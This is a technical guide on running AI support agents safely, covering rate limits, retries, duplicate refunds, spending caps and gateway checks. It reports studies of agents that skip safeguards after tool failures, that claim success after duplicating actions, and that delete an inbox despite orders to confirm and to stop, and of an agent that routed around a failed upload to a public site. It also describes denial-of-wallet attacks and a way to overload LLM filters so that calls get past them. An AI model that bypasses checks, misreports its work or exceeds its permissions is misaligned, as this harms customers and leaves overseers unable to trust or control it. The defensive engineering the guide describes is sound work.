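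Agents completed 59 percent of tasks when the message said only "Operation failed", compared with 5 percent when it accurately explained the limit. An agent that doesn't know about a limit is more likely to try again, which helped in this test but would make a real overload worse. Xu and Wu also examined 150 popular MCP servers and found 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step. Of these, 20 said to wait and retry, and none named the call to make.

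It is better to have the host program or gateway do the waiting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out rules for a host program whose model provider refuses a request, and the same rules suit tools. If the provider states a wait of a minute or less, the program waits and retries a few times. If the wait is longer, the program switches to an alternative or stops, and tells the user when to try again. It never retries when the customer has used up a paid plan, because waiting a few seconds won't restore it.

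### How retries multiply

Suppose the payment system is down, and the shop has three layers of software that each make up to three attempts. The model requests the refund three times. For each request, the host program calls the tool server three times, and for each of those calls, the tool server contacts the payment system three times. One refund therefore produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a system that is already down.

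This is the worst case, in which every attempt fails. If half the attempts fail, each layer makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts on average, and the total is about 5.4 calls. Mehan and Saluja (2026) give the general formula in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, but found that it overstates the load. In one simulated failure, the formula predicted about ten times the normal traffic, but the actual figure was 1.34 times, mainly because full queues rejected calls.

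Even that smaller increase lowered the completion rate. In the same simulation, a chain of five services completed 55.4 percent of requests with no retries and 41.5 percent with ordinary retries, because the repeated calls took queue places from new requests. The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry.

That layer should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay. Agyemang and colleagues double the wait each time and add a random delay of up to one base interval. With a base of one second, an agent waits between one and two seconds, then between two and three, then between four and five. Without the random delay, 20 agents refused at the same moment would all retry together. If the service gives every agent the same Retry-After value, the shop should add a random delay to that too.

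*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes a simulation of 100 agents that all switch to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. The provider needs at least six minutes to serve one request from each agent. If the agents all retry every second, they send up to 6,000 requests a minute and keep the provider overloaded. Such retries are common in ordinary software. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in popular Python projects, of which 31 percent had no delay between retries and only one used a random delay.

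A circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls to a failing service. In Agyemang and colleagues' version, it opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, and rejects every call for ten seconds without contacting the service. It then lets one call through as a test. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker opens again.

A less drastic option is a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of normal traffic. Mehan and Saluja's version starts at 20 percent and shrinks when failures increase or the service reports an overload. In their simulation, 54.9 percent of requests completed with this budget, almost as many as with no retries. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that GitHub is adding retry limits and budgets after an outage of more than seven hours.

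### Refunds that go out twice

A 429 error normally means that the service did nothing, so repeating the call is safe. A timeout means only that no answer came. The payment may have gone through without its confirmation, as in the kettle refund that was paid twice, or the request may have been lost or still be on its way. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem with calls to models: some services have returned timeout errors for requests that they went on to finish, so a retry can start the same work again.

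Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested how agents handle this uncertainty in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, checking the agents' actions against a hidden record of every completed action. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they caused a duplicate in 56 percent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74 percent, and the agent saw no error.

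Checking can't solve the problem of a delayed request, because an agent that finds no refund can't tell whether its original request is delayed or lost. If it tries again, it will pay the customer twice if the original arrives later, but if it never tries again, the customer stays unpaid if the original was lost.

People also can't rely on the agent to report duplicate actions. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. These results may understate the problem, because the instructions told the agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent in the cases where checking could have prevented them.

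The host program can prevent duplicate refunds by attaching a unique number, called an idempotency key, to the refund request and using the same number for every retry. The payment system stores the number with the result, and if it receives the number again, it returns the earlier result without paying again. When Li's simulated services accepted such numbers for every action that needed them, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original number caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the number out at first or changed it for the retry.

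Software should therefore create the number and keep it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the correct number alongside a useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct number in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the correct number.

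*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the number from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the time period. At the shop, the number would then change if another agent took over the email or the retry fell into the next time period, and the customer could get two refunds. The shop can instead create one number for each refund an employee approves, and use it no matter which agent makes the call.

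The shop's rule that refunds can't exceed the order's price also gives some protection, provided the tool server adds up earlier refunds. It would block a second refund of 42.00, but a repeated goodwill payment of 10.00 would go through four times before the rule blocked it.

If the payment company doesn't accept request numbers, the shop can ask whether requests expire. The NSA recommends adding expiry times to MCP messages. If the payment system ignored any refund request older than two minutes, the agent could safely wait that long, check whether the refund had gone through, and try again if it hadn't. In Li's experiment, waiting two minutes worked in 99 percent of runs when every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84 percent of runs.

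Automatic retries helped in one study and did harm in another, and the two studies retried different kinds of calls. Agyemang and colleagues retried requests to a language model, which use tokens but change nothing else, and found retries the most useful part of their system. Li's software repeated payments, emails and other actions after timeouts, which cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. When it retried only after errors that clearly meant nothing had happened, the agents did about as well as without automatic retries. The shop can let its software retry lookups freely, but a refund only if it reuses the original request number or the first attempt was clearly refused.

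### When an agent finds a less safe route

A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task. Suppose the shop's agent has to check the warehouse's records before it refunds a returned kettle. If the warehouse tool has reached its rate limit but the refund tool still works, the agent can wait, stop, or skip the check and issue the refund.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice with seven models and 12 tasks. Each task had a safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or confirming access before querying a database. Each model ran every task three times under each of three conditions, for 756 runs in total. In one condition everything worked, in another the researchers made random tools fail, and in the third they made the safeguard fail.

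Agents dropped the safeguard after a failure in 41 of the 249 runs where failures targeted it, and in 9 of the 247 runs where failures were random. Random failures affected fewer runs, which explains part of the difference. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped the safeguard, so a company that checked only whether the work was done would have missed the problem in those runs.

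In 84 of the 251 runs without faults, the agent still acted without the required protection. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36. Most of the seven models tested are old and none is a current leading model, so these rates are a poor guide to how a new agent would behave.

In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a safeguard more often when the protective service could fail repeatedly. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Agents also went ahead in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

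An attacker can cause such a failure without writing any hostile instructions. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who controls another program on the same account and uses it to exhaust the shared allowance of a scanning service. The agent's scan then fails while its upload tool keeps working. At the shop, a flood of emails about returns might use up the warehouse tool's allowance in the same way. Safety checks should therefore have an allowance that ordinary work can't use up.

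The shop also has to make the check unavoidable. Ma and colleagues built a gate that refuses an action unless the system holds current proof of the safeguard. In another 864 runs, protection was lost 97 times, but never in the 576 runs that used the gate. The researchers acknowledge that a correctly built gate should produce exactly this result. Refusal alone can also leave work undone. With GPT-4o mini and a failing service, agents completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only blocked them, and 21 of 33 when it also explained a safe alternative. The shop's refund server can enforce the check by looking up the warehouse record itself, and can provide a safe alternative by queuing the refund for an employee if the lookup fails.

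### Limits for 20 support agents

Suppose the shop now runs 20 support agents through the payment company's refund interface, which accepts 100 calls a minute in total. Five employees supervise four agents each. Each refund takes three calls, which look up the payment, issue the refund and confirm it. The agents together normally handle 60 refunds an hour, which takes about three calls a minute, so the limits should matter only when requests come in bursts or an agent gets stuck in a loop.

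Giving each agent five calls a minute would use the full 100 and leave nothing for the employees' own software. The shop can set overlapping limits instead, each with its own token bucket.

| What the limit covers | Capacity | Refill | Most calls that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: all agents' calls to the refund interface | 20 | 60 a minute | 80 in any minute |
| Agent: all calls by one agent | 5 | 6 a minute | 11 in any minute |
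| User: all calls by one employee's agents and their sub-agents | 10 | 15 a minute | 25 in any minute |
| Type of action: refunds issued by one agent | 3 | 6 an hour | 9 in any hour |
| Type of action: refunds issued by all agents | 10 | 80 an hour | 90 in any hour |

The gateway lets a call through only if every bucket that applies to it holds a permit. A lookup needs three permits, and issuing a refund needs five. If the shop runs several copies of the gateway, they have to share one set of buckets, because three copies counting separately would allow three times as many calls.

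If 20 agents each check five pending refunds at nine in the morning, they make 100 calls. The gateway lets 20 through immediately and the rest at one a second, so the last waits 80 seconds. Without the gateway, the agents could use the payment company's whole allowance in the first second, and the company would refuse any more calls for the rest of the minute.

If one agent gets stuck repeating a lookup, its own limit soon holds it to six calls a minute, and the other 19 can keep working. If an agent issues false refunds, it can issue nine in an hour, worth 378.00 at 42.00 each. If all 20 go wrong in the same hour, the shop loses at most 3,780.00, compared with 252,000 under the payment company's limit alone.

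The gateway should hold a lookup call that exceeds its rate limit until a permit becomes available, but refer a refund call that exceeds its limit to an employee. Calls that cancel a pending refund need their own small allowance so that they don't wait behind the calls that caused the problem.

### Signs of a bad limit, and how to test for them

If a limit is too tight, the system refuses agents' tool calls on ordinary days, queues grow at the same hour every morning, and employees find unfinished tasks. Refunds without a matching warehouse check are a more serious sign, because they suggest that agents are working around a refusal.

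Sometimes the error message doesn't show that a limit caused the failure. *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026), a notice about a GitHub service, describes a surge of traffic in February that exceeded an internal limit. About 154,000 users had requests refused with a general server error, code 500. This matters for refunds because a 500, unlike a 429, leaves open whether the refund went through. In Li's experiment, even the strongest models caused duplicates in 8 percent of runs when a 500 error followed an action that had succeeded.

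Nobody complains when a limit is too loose, so the shop has to look for other signs. The payment company may refuse calls before the shop's own gateway does, or a single agent may be able to take most of the shared allowance or make a hundred refunds at night without triggering an alert. The shop should compare its limits with the busiest legitimate hour in its records and lower any that are far above it.

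Before changing anything, the shop should find out who is making the calls. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a developer who ran 20 agent sessions on one GitLab account that kept reaching its limit. The developer suspected the agents until he or she traced the calls. The gateway's log should therefore record the agent, the employee and the tool for every call, and mark retries.

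The shop can load-test its limits against a fake refund server, so that no real money moves. Agyemang and colleagues did this with a simulated model service that enforced a rate limit and could add delays and connection errors. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, all 5 agents finished without coordination, but in separate tests with 10, 20 and 50 agents, every agent failed. When a scheduler controlled the requests, at most 10 percent failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the uncoordinated results are close to a worst case. Even so, a test with 5 agents can miss failures that appear with 20.

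The shop's fake server should accept 100 calls a minute and keep its own record of every refund. The shop starts all 20 agents at once, then later puts one into a loop to see whether the other 19 can finish. The server tests for duplicate refunds by paying some without sending a confirmation and paying others 90 seconds late. The shop also makes the warehouse tool return 429 errors while the refund tool keeps working. It then takes the fake server down for five minutes and counts the calls that arrive when it comes back.

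The agents pass if the server's record shows every approved refund exactly once and no refund without a warehouse check, and if the server never refused a call for exceeding the limit of 100 a minute. The agents' own reports don't count, because agents often report success after causing a duplicate refund.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and delays, drops or alters the responses. It can produce many of these failures without changes to the agent or its tools. The researchers based its mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public MCP projects. About 91 percent of those faults lasted until somebody fixed them, so retrying would not have helped. Bug reports probably exaggerate that share, because people are more likely to report a problem that persists.

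With these faults, the agents' average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its normal score as one with 20 billion. Both came from the same family of open models, so the result may not apply to others. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that a larger model will cope better with failing tools. It should repeat the load test whenever it changes the model, the host program or the number of agents.

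## Limiting what an agent can spend

A rate limit counts calls, but model providers charge for text, and each call in a long task usually contains more text than the one before. An agent that makes only six calls a minute can therefore still run up a large bill. To prevent this, the shop needs a budget that caps the total an agent may use in a task or a period.

### How the cost of a task grows

On every turn, the host program sends the model the whole conversation again, including the earlier tool calls and their results. If each turn adds *s* text tokens, the first call contains *s*, the second 2*s* and the *n*th *ns*. The total input over *n* turns is

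*s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

With *s* = 2,000, a task of 100 turns uses 10.1 million input text tokens, although the finished conversation contains only 200,000. A task of 200 turns uses 40.2 million, almost four times as many.

Most providers offer caching, which means they store the conversation they have already processed and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input text tokens and $0.20 per million read from the cache. Storing text costs extra. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a storage rate of 1.25 times the input price for the company's other recent models. At that rate, storage for Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $10 per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million tokens for input, $1 for cached input and $12.50 for storage.

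| Input cost of 100 turns | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $80.80 | $101.00 |
| With caching | $3.98 | $12.40 |

With caching, the shop pays to store each of the 200,000 text tokens once and reads the other 9.9 million from the cache. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 text tokens in each turn, its output adds $2.00 to the cost on Fable 5.2.

Much of the saving disappears if the agent has to wait. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes. If an employee takes ten minutes to approve a refund just before the 100th turn, the next call has to store the whole conversation again, and its input costs $2.00 instead of about $0.06. Long conversations can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for calls with more than 272,000 input text tokens, a threshold this agent would pass on its 137th turn.

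Tool descriptions also add tokens to every call. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that input length grows roughly in line with the number of tools switched on. If the descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, they add a million over 100 turns. Failed calls are expensive too, because each retry resends the history with another error message added.

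### Khan's catalogue of overruns

The best collection of real cases is in *Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Khan (2026). Khan searched the public issue reports of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a reported problem with runaway costs. Terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 110 relevant reports from 2023 to April 2026. Users described an actual overrun in 63 of these. Most of the others are requests for a budget feature or maintainers' admissions that one was missing or broken.

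Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the software hid or miscounted | 22 |
| Growing conversation history | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the reports independently, the two sorters agreed only moderately on the causes (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much better on the type of report (0.84). The paper's dates are also inconsistent, since it attributes 109 cases to two searches in 2025, yet 15 of the 110 cases date from 2026.

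The largest reported loss was about $2,150, from a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code after it got stuck in a loop while condensing its own conversation history. A component meant only to observe an agent used up to two million tokens in one call. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but the search covered complaints about overruns, which were very unlikely to include such cases.

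Khan doesn't estimate how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for projects that had them. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12.

Some loops begin with a harmless request. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord that got into long, costly exchanges. They also readily started background processes with no end condition. A cap on the agent's turns doesn't stop such a process, which can keep running after the agent has finished.

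### Attacks that run up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone makes the victim pay for useless work. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a tool the agent already uses. The tool returns a plausible result with a lot of padding and a reason for the agent to call it again. The host program keeps the result in the conversation, so the victim pays for the padding again on every later turn. The attacker doesn't need a password or any access to the victim's computer.

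The researchers tested six versions of the attack on six families of models. Some versions spread the calls over several tools, and others began with short results and lengthened them later. Across 243 runs, some of them without an attack, the largest total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. The ordinary 100-turn task above reaches 5,050 without any attacker, so prices are a better guide to the damage than this ratio. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions. The researchers limited turns and spending in their live tests, so an agent without those limits could run up a larger bill.

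An attacker can also drive up an agent's spending with many calls that each return a short result. For *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 malicious tools on three servers and mixed them with ordinary ones. Some tools required repeated verification, some sent the agent back to an earlier stage of its work, and others added unrelated subtasks. Each call looked reasonable, but together the calls formed a loop.

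The researchers tried this on the coding agent Qwen-Code with seven programming problems that every model could normally solve. Average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. In the worst case, MiniMax-M2 went from 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million. They allowed up to 1,000 turns per session and didn't test stricter limits, which would have reduced these figures.

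Checking the quality of the agent's answers may not reveal the attack. In a separate test with science questions, most models' accuracy barely changed while their token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8. On programming questions, however, three models fell below 10 percent accuracy. Shortening the models' reasoning didn't reliably help either, because the extra usage came from the number of calls.

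Attackers can also target the filters that check an agent's tool calls, if those filters are language models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text in a web page or document can make such a filter write a much longer analysis than it needs. Across eight leading models, the filter used 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In a system of several agents, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148, and one hostile document could delay every agent that shared the filter.

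If the filter's analysis has a length limit, the host program also needs a rule for calls the filter didn't finish checking. If the program lets them through, an attacker can get past the filter by making it reach the limit, and if it blocks them, an attacker can stop the agent from working. The shop should block an unchecked refund or email and pass it to an employee. It should also give each agent its own share of the filter's capacity, and count the filter's text tokens toward the same budget as the agent's.

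### What each cap can and can't limit

| Cap | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Endless loops | A few very long results can be expensive |
| Size of each tool result | Growth of the conversation | Many short results can add up |
| Depth and number of sub-agents | Work that multiplies through delegation | One sub-agent can run for hours |
| Money | The total bill | The task may stop halfway |

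A cap on turns is the easiest limit to set, and many frameworks have one. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, agents built with OpenAI's developer kit could take up to 40 turns, and those built with LangGraph could take up to 25 steps, the framework's default. The units differ because LangGraph counts a model call and the tool calls that follow it as separate steps, so 25 steps allow about 12 rounds of tool use.

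A cap on turns also limits cost only loosely. At 2,000 text tokens a turn, 40 turns on Fable 5.2 cost $13.12 in input without caching. If the first tool result contains another 100,000 text tokens, the remaining 39 turns cost $31.20 more. Khan found that some step limits let agents spend up to 14 times the intended amount.

Capping the size of tool results deals with this, but cutting off the end may remove the one line the agent needs. Khan reports that a maintainer of the agent framework smolagents rejected such cuts because they "would introduce silent errors". It is safer to keep the full result outside the conversation and give the model a short version with the relevant facts.

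Zhang and colleagues compared these approaches using models from two providers. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other when ordinary software condensed the history. When the software deleted old results instead, they completed 2 of 12 with each provider. On another set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 percent more than condensing or deleting.

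Delegation can multiply the bill quickly. If an agent can start five sub-agents, and each of those can start five more, three levels produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. A thousand sub-agents that each ran the 100-turn task would cost about $4,000 even with caching. The shop should cap both the depth of delegation and the total number of sub-agents, and take every sub-agent's spending from the budget of the agent that started it.

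A cap on money covers all of these causes, as long as it includes tool fees. A budget of $1 per email doesn't stop an attacker from sending a thousand emails, so the shop also needs a daily limit. But if all customers share that limit, the attacker can use it up and leave real customers without answers. Adding a smaller limit for each sender makes this harder.

Caps work better in combination. Zhang and colleagues limited the length of each call, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against three settings of these limits and stopped every one. The check on growth usually triggered first, often on the second turn, and its middle setting raised only two false alarms in 1,050 ordinary cases. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most designed to stay below the growth limit.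 The combined caps stopped all seven before any had cost more than 10.5 cents.

The same middle setting also interrupted all 60 of the legitimate tasks tested that had 8 to 12 steps. It allowed only five tool turns in a row, so every task stopped on the sixth. The shop should check any cap against its longest ordinary tasks before enforcing it.

Few projects have such limits in their code. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software and found a visible safeguard of this kind in 71. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they argue that the limits belong in the host program, and the scan didn't cover host programs as such.

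### Reserving money before each call

If software adds up the cost only after a call returns, it can't stop the call that exceeds the budget. Khan tested this with a looping task and a budget of two cents. Five common set-ups, which either counted steps or recorded costs afterwards, overspent in all 30 runs.

Khan's own software never overspent, because it reserved the money before each call. It uses the input length and the maximum output length to estimate the most the call could cost. It subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little is left. When the call finishes, the software returns the unused part to the budget.

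For a single agent, checking afterwards usually means overspending by one call, which matters little if the budget is much larger than two cents. Parallel sub-agents can overspend by far more. Suppose $1 remains in a shared budget and 20 sub-agents are each about to make a $0.50 call. If all 20 check the budget before any of them has recorded a cost, they all find $1 available and go ahead, spending $10 in total.

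Khan reproduced this on a tiny scale, with three sub-agents and a budget of 0.06 cents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so the budget covered only two. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded its cost, and together they spent 0.069 cents. Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it, and the sub-agents stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

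The lock let only one sub-agent work, because the software reserved 0.031 cents for each call and two reservations would exceed the 0.06-cent budget. In another test, Khan raised the budget to 0.1 cents and divided it equally among the three sub-agents in advance, and all of them finished within it. Dividing the budget is simpler than sharing it, but one sub-agent may run out while another has money left over.

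Khan's main proposal is to write budgets in the programming language Rust, which can reject code that lets two sub-agents spend the same money. This prevents a programmer's mistake, but an ordinary counter with a correct lock enforced the cap just as well in the tests.

Accurate estimates are harder to get. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. Asking the provider to count the text tokens first made the estimate almost exact but added about one to two seconds to each call. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which the provider bills for but the usual output limit doesn't cover, so a reservation may be too small. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's reasoning limits.

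### Releasing money as the work advances

A fixed budget stops an agent that has nearly finished at the same point as one that is making no progress. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing money in stages on 24 tasks. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent completed 13. It completed 22 when the cap started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 after the host program had verified its progress. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger budget. But staging has the advantage of still limiting an agent that makes no progress to about $0.10.

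In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that limits what an agent can spend on each step of a task. The host program starts with a fixed plan that gives each step its own tools and a test for completion. Each step receives its budget only once, when the steps it depends on are complete. The budget is based on what similar tasks needed in ordinary use, and restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it. A gateway reserves text tokens before each model call, then adjusts the reservation to match actual use.

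The host program checks the business's own records to see whether the work is done and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. At the shop, it could wait until the kettle appears in the warehouse's records before releasing the budget for a refund. After each step, the program replaces the conversation with a short set of facts for the next step, so the history doesn't keep growing.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks, including airline and retail ones, with two inexpensive models. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but no budgets. Without an attack, the system and the comparison agent completed about the same share of tasks and used almost the same number of text tokens. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, under the strongest version of each attack.

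| Attack | Text tokens without budgets | Text tokens with budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding repeated in several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down from 57% to 43% |
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up from 43% to 48% |

The system saved the most when a single result was enormous. It saved little on false errors because the attack contained at most four of them. Under repeated padding, the agent spent 22.5 percent less but also finished fewer tasks, which could satisfy an attacker who mainly wants to disrupt the shop's service.

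The approach also needs a plan and a reliable test of completion for every kind of task. The shop could write both for refunds, because the order, the warehouse record and the payment are all in its databases. It would struggle to write them for a question such as which kettle is quietest. For questions like that, it is more practical to give the agent a small fixed budget and have an employee available to take over.

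### When the money runs out halfway

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a kettle that hasn't shipped for a larger one. The agent cancels the old order, but its budget runs out before it places the new one. A hard stop keeps the bill down but leaves the customer with no kettle and no explanation. If another agent restarts the task, it may find no active order and tell the customer there is nothing to exchange.

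Software often responds badly when an agent reaches a limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's developer kit on what happens at the turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

The shop can avoid many half-finished tasks by checking the budget before the first action that is hard to undo. If cancelling the order, placing the new one and writing to the customer take three model calls, the agent shouldn't cancel anything until it has reserved enough for all three. On the 30th turn of the earlier example, those calls would contain 186,000 input tokens. The shop should reserve about $1.90 for them, plus the cost of the output, in case the cache has expired and the calls have to store the conversation again.

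Chen and colleagues set aside part of the total budget at the start so that interrupted tasks can continue. This reserve is never refilled, and the number of attempts is limited, because otherwise an attacker could get the agent a new budget by making it fail. In their tests with Qwen, agents with the reserve completed 55 to 64 percent of tasks under attack, depending on the type of attack, compared with 21 to 31 percent without it. The agents used less than 40 percent of the reserve.

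Before work resumes, the host program has to find out what the agent has already done. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, it keeps actions that succeeded and may repeat those confirmed not to have happened. If it's unclear whether an action happened, the program must check the business's records, and if they don't settle the question, it must not repeat the action. It also keeps the money for an unfinished call reserved until the actual cost is confirmed, since the provider may still charge for the call.

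If no recovery money is left, the agent should stop and an employee should take over. The host program can prepare the handover without another model call by listing the actions the order system has confirmed, those still to do, and any with an unknown outcome. In the kettle example, the employee would see that the old order is cancelled and the new one hasn't been placed, and could place it by hand.

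## Checking and recording each tool call

The shop now has rules on which tools the agent may use, how many refunds it may issue and how much it may spend. The agent can break any of these rules unless software outside the model enforces them at a point that every tool call must pass through.

### Four places to put a rule

A shop might have a rule that a refund can't exceed the price of the order. It can write the rule into the model's instructions, or have the host program, a gateway or the payment company enforce it.

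| Where the rule sits | What the check can draw on | How an ordinary mistake defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole conversation | The model misreads the rule or drops it |
| Host program | The conversation and the call | A user clicks "don't ask again" |
| Gateway | Calls from all agents, and the shop's own records | Someone connects a tool server directly |
| Tool provider | The token, the parameters and its own records | The token's scope is too wide, or the provider offers no such limit |

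An instruction is the weakest of the four because nothing stops a call that breaks it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

A host program can refuse a call, but its users often switch the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Some users allow every command that starts with `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. The vendor can still stop other people from loosening the checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete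 User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings files can't switch on either of Claude Code's two riskier modes, so downloading someone else's project won't turn them on.

A gateway applies the same rule to every host program in the company, but only to calls that go through it. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and sent its request straight to Railway, so the request would have bypassed a gateway in front of the agent's approved tools. The tool provider receives every call, whatever its route, so the payment company can cap every refund at the original payment, though it knows little about the reason for the refund. The shop should therefore set its most important limits at both the gateway and the provider.

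### Closing the other routes

To stop the agent from bypassing the gateway, the shop has to keep the payment token out of the agent's reach and block other connections. A sandbox around the agent's software does part of this. The NSA recommends isolating each tool separately with features built into the operating system, such as AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor or SELinux on Linux.

The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing traffic that permits only specific addresses and methods (types of web request). The shop could then let the agent fetch a courier's tracking page but not submit anything to it. Permitting a whole website is riskier if anyone can open an account there, because an attacker could get the agent to upload data to the attacker's account. The agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to publish a report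 on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but the company's automatic reviewer blocked it.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that every new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation. Network rules also don't keep systems separate when the agent itself connects them. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that an agent with access to several tool servers can carry data from one to another, even if the servers can't reach each other.

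### One refund through the gateway

An employee asks the agent to deal with the email about the broken kettle, and the agent requests a refund of 42.00 on order 58213. The gateway first verifies who is calling by checking the agent's key against the shop's register of agents and the employee's login against the list of people who may issue refunds. A name written in the call isn't proof of identity, because the model can write any name.

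Next it checks the parameters. The NSA advises checking every call against a fixed format and expected range, and rejecting calls with missing fields or oversized values. The amount must be a positive number, the order must exist, and the call can't contain extra fields, such as a different card number.

The gateway then compares the call with the task. The employee opened an email from the customer who placed order 58213, so a refund on order 58214 fails this check, even though the agent's permissions cover both orders. The gateway also checks the call against the warehouse's record, the rate limits and the budget. It can then allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.

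The shop's rules require an employee's approval for a refund. The approval has to cover this exact call, because software can otherwise show a person one action and carry out another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this problem, called approval laundering. The gateway can prevent it by storing a hash of the call it displayed. If anything changes the amount to 420.00 after the employee clicks "approve", the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the call.

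The gateway attaches a token for the payment system and sends the request only after the call passes its checks. The agent never sees the token, so hostile text can't make the agent reveal it. The gateway records its decision before sending the request and the result afterwards, so a crash between the two still leaves evidence that a payment may have gone out.

### Why each call needs its own decision

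The gateway has to repeat these checks for the next refund, even if it looks the same as the last one. In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the agent kept using an "allow" stored at start-up for account functions that should have required a new decision each time, so the attacker didn't need to defeat a check. The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and permission for every request.

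At the shop, a permission decision can go out of date within minutes because an employee leaves the company, a colleague refunds the same order by phone, or the agent reads a hostile email. A permission stored at nine in the morning doesn't reflect any of these later events.

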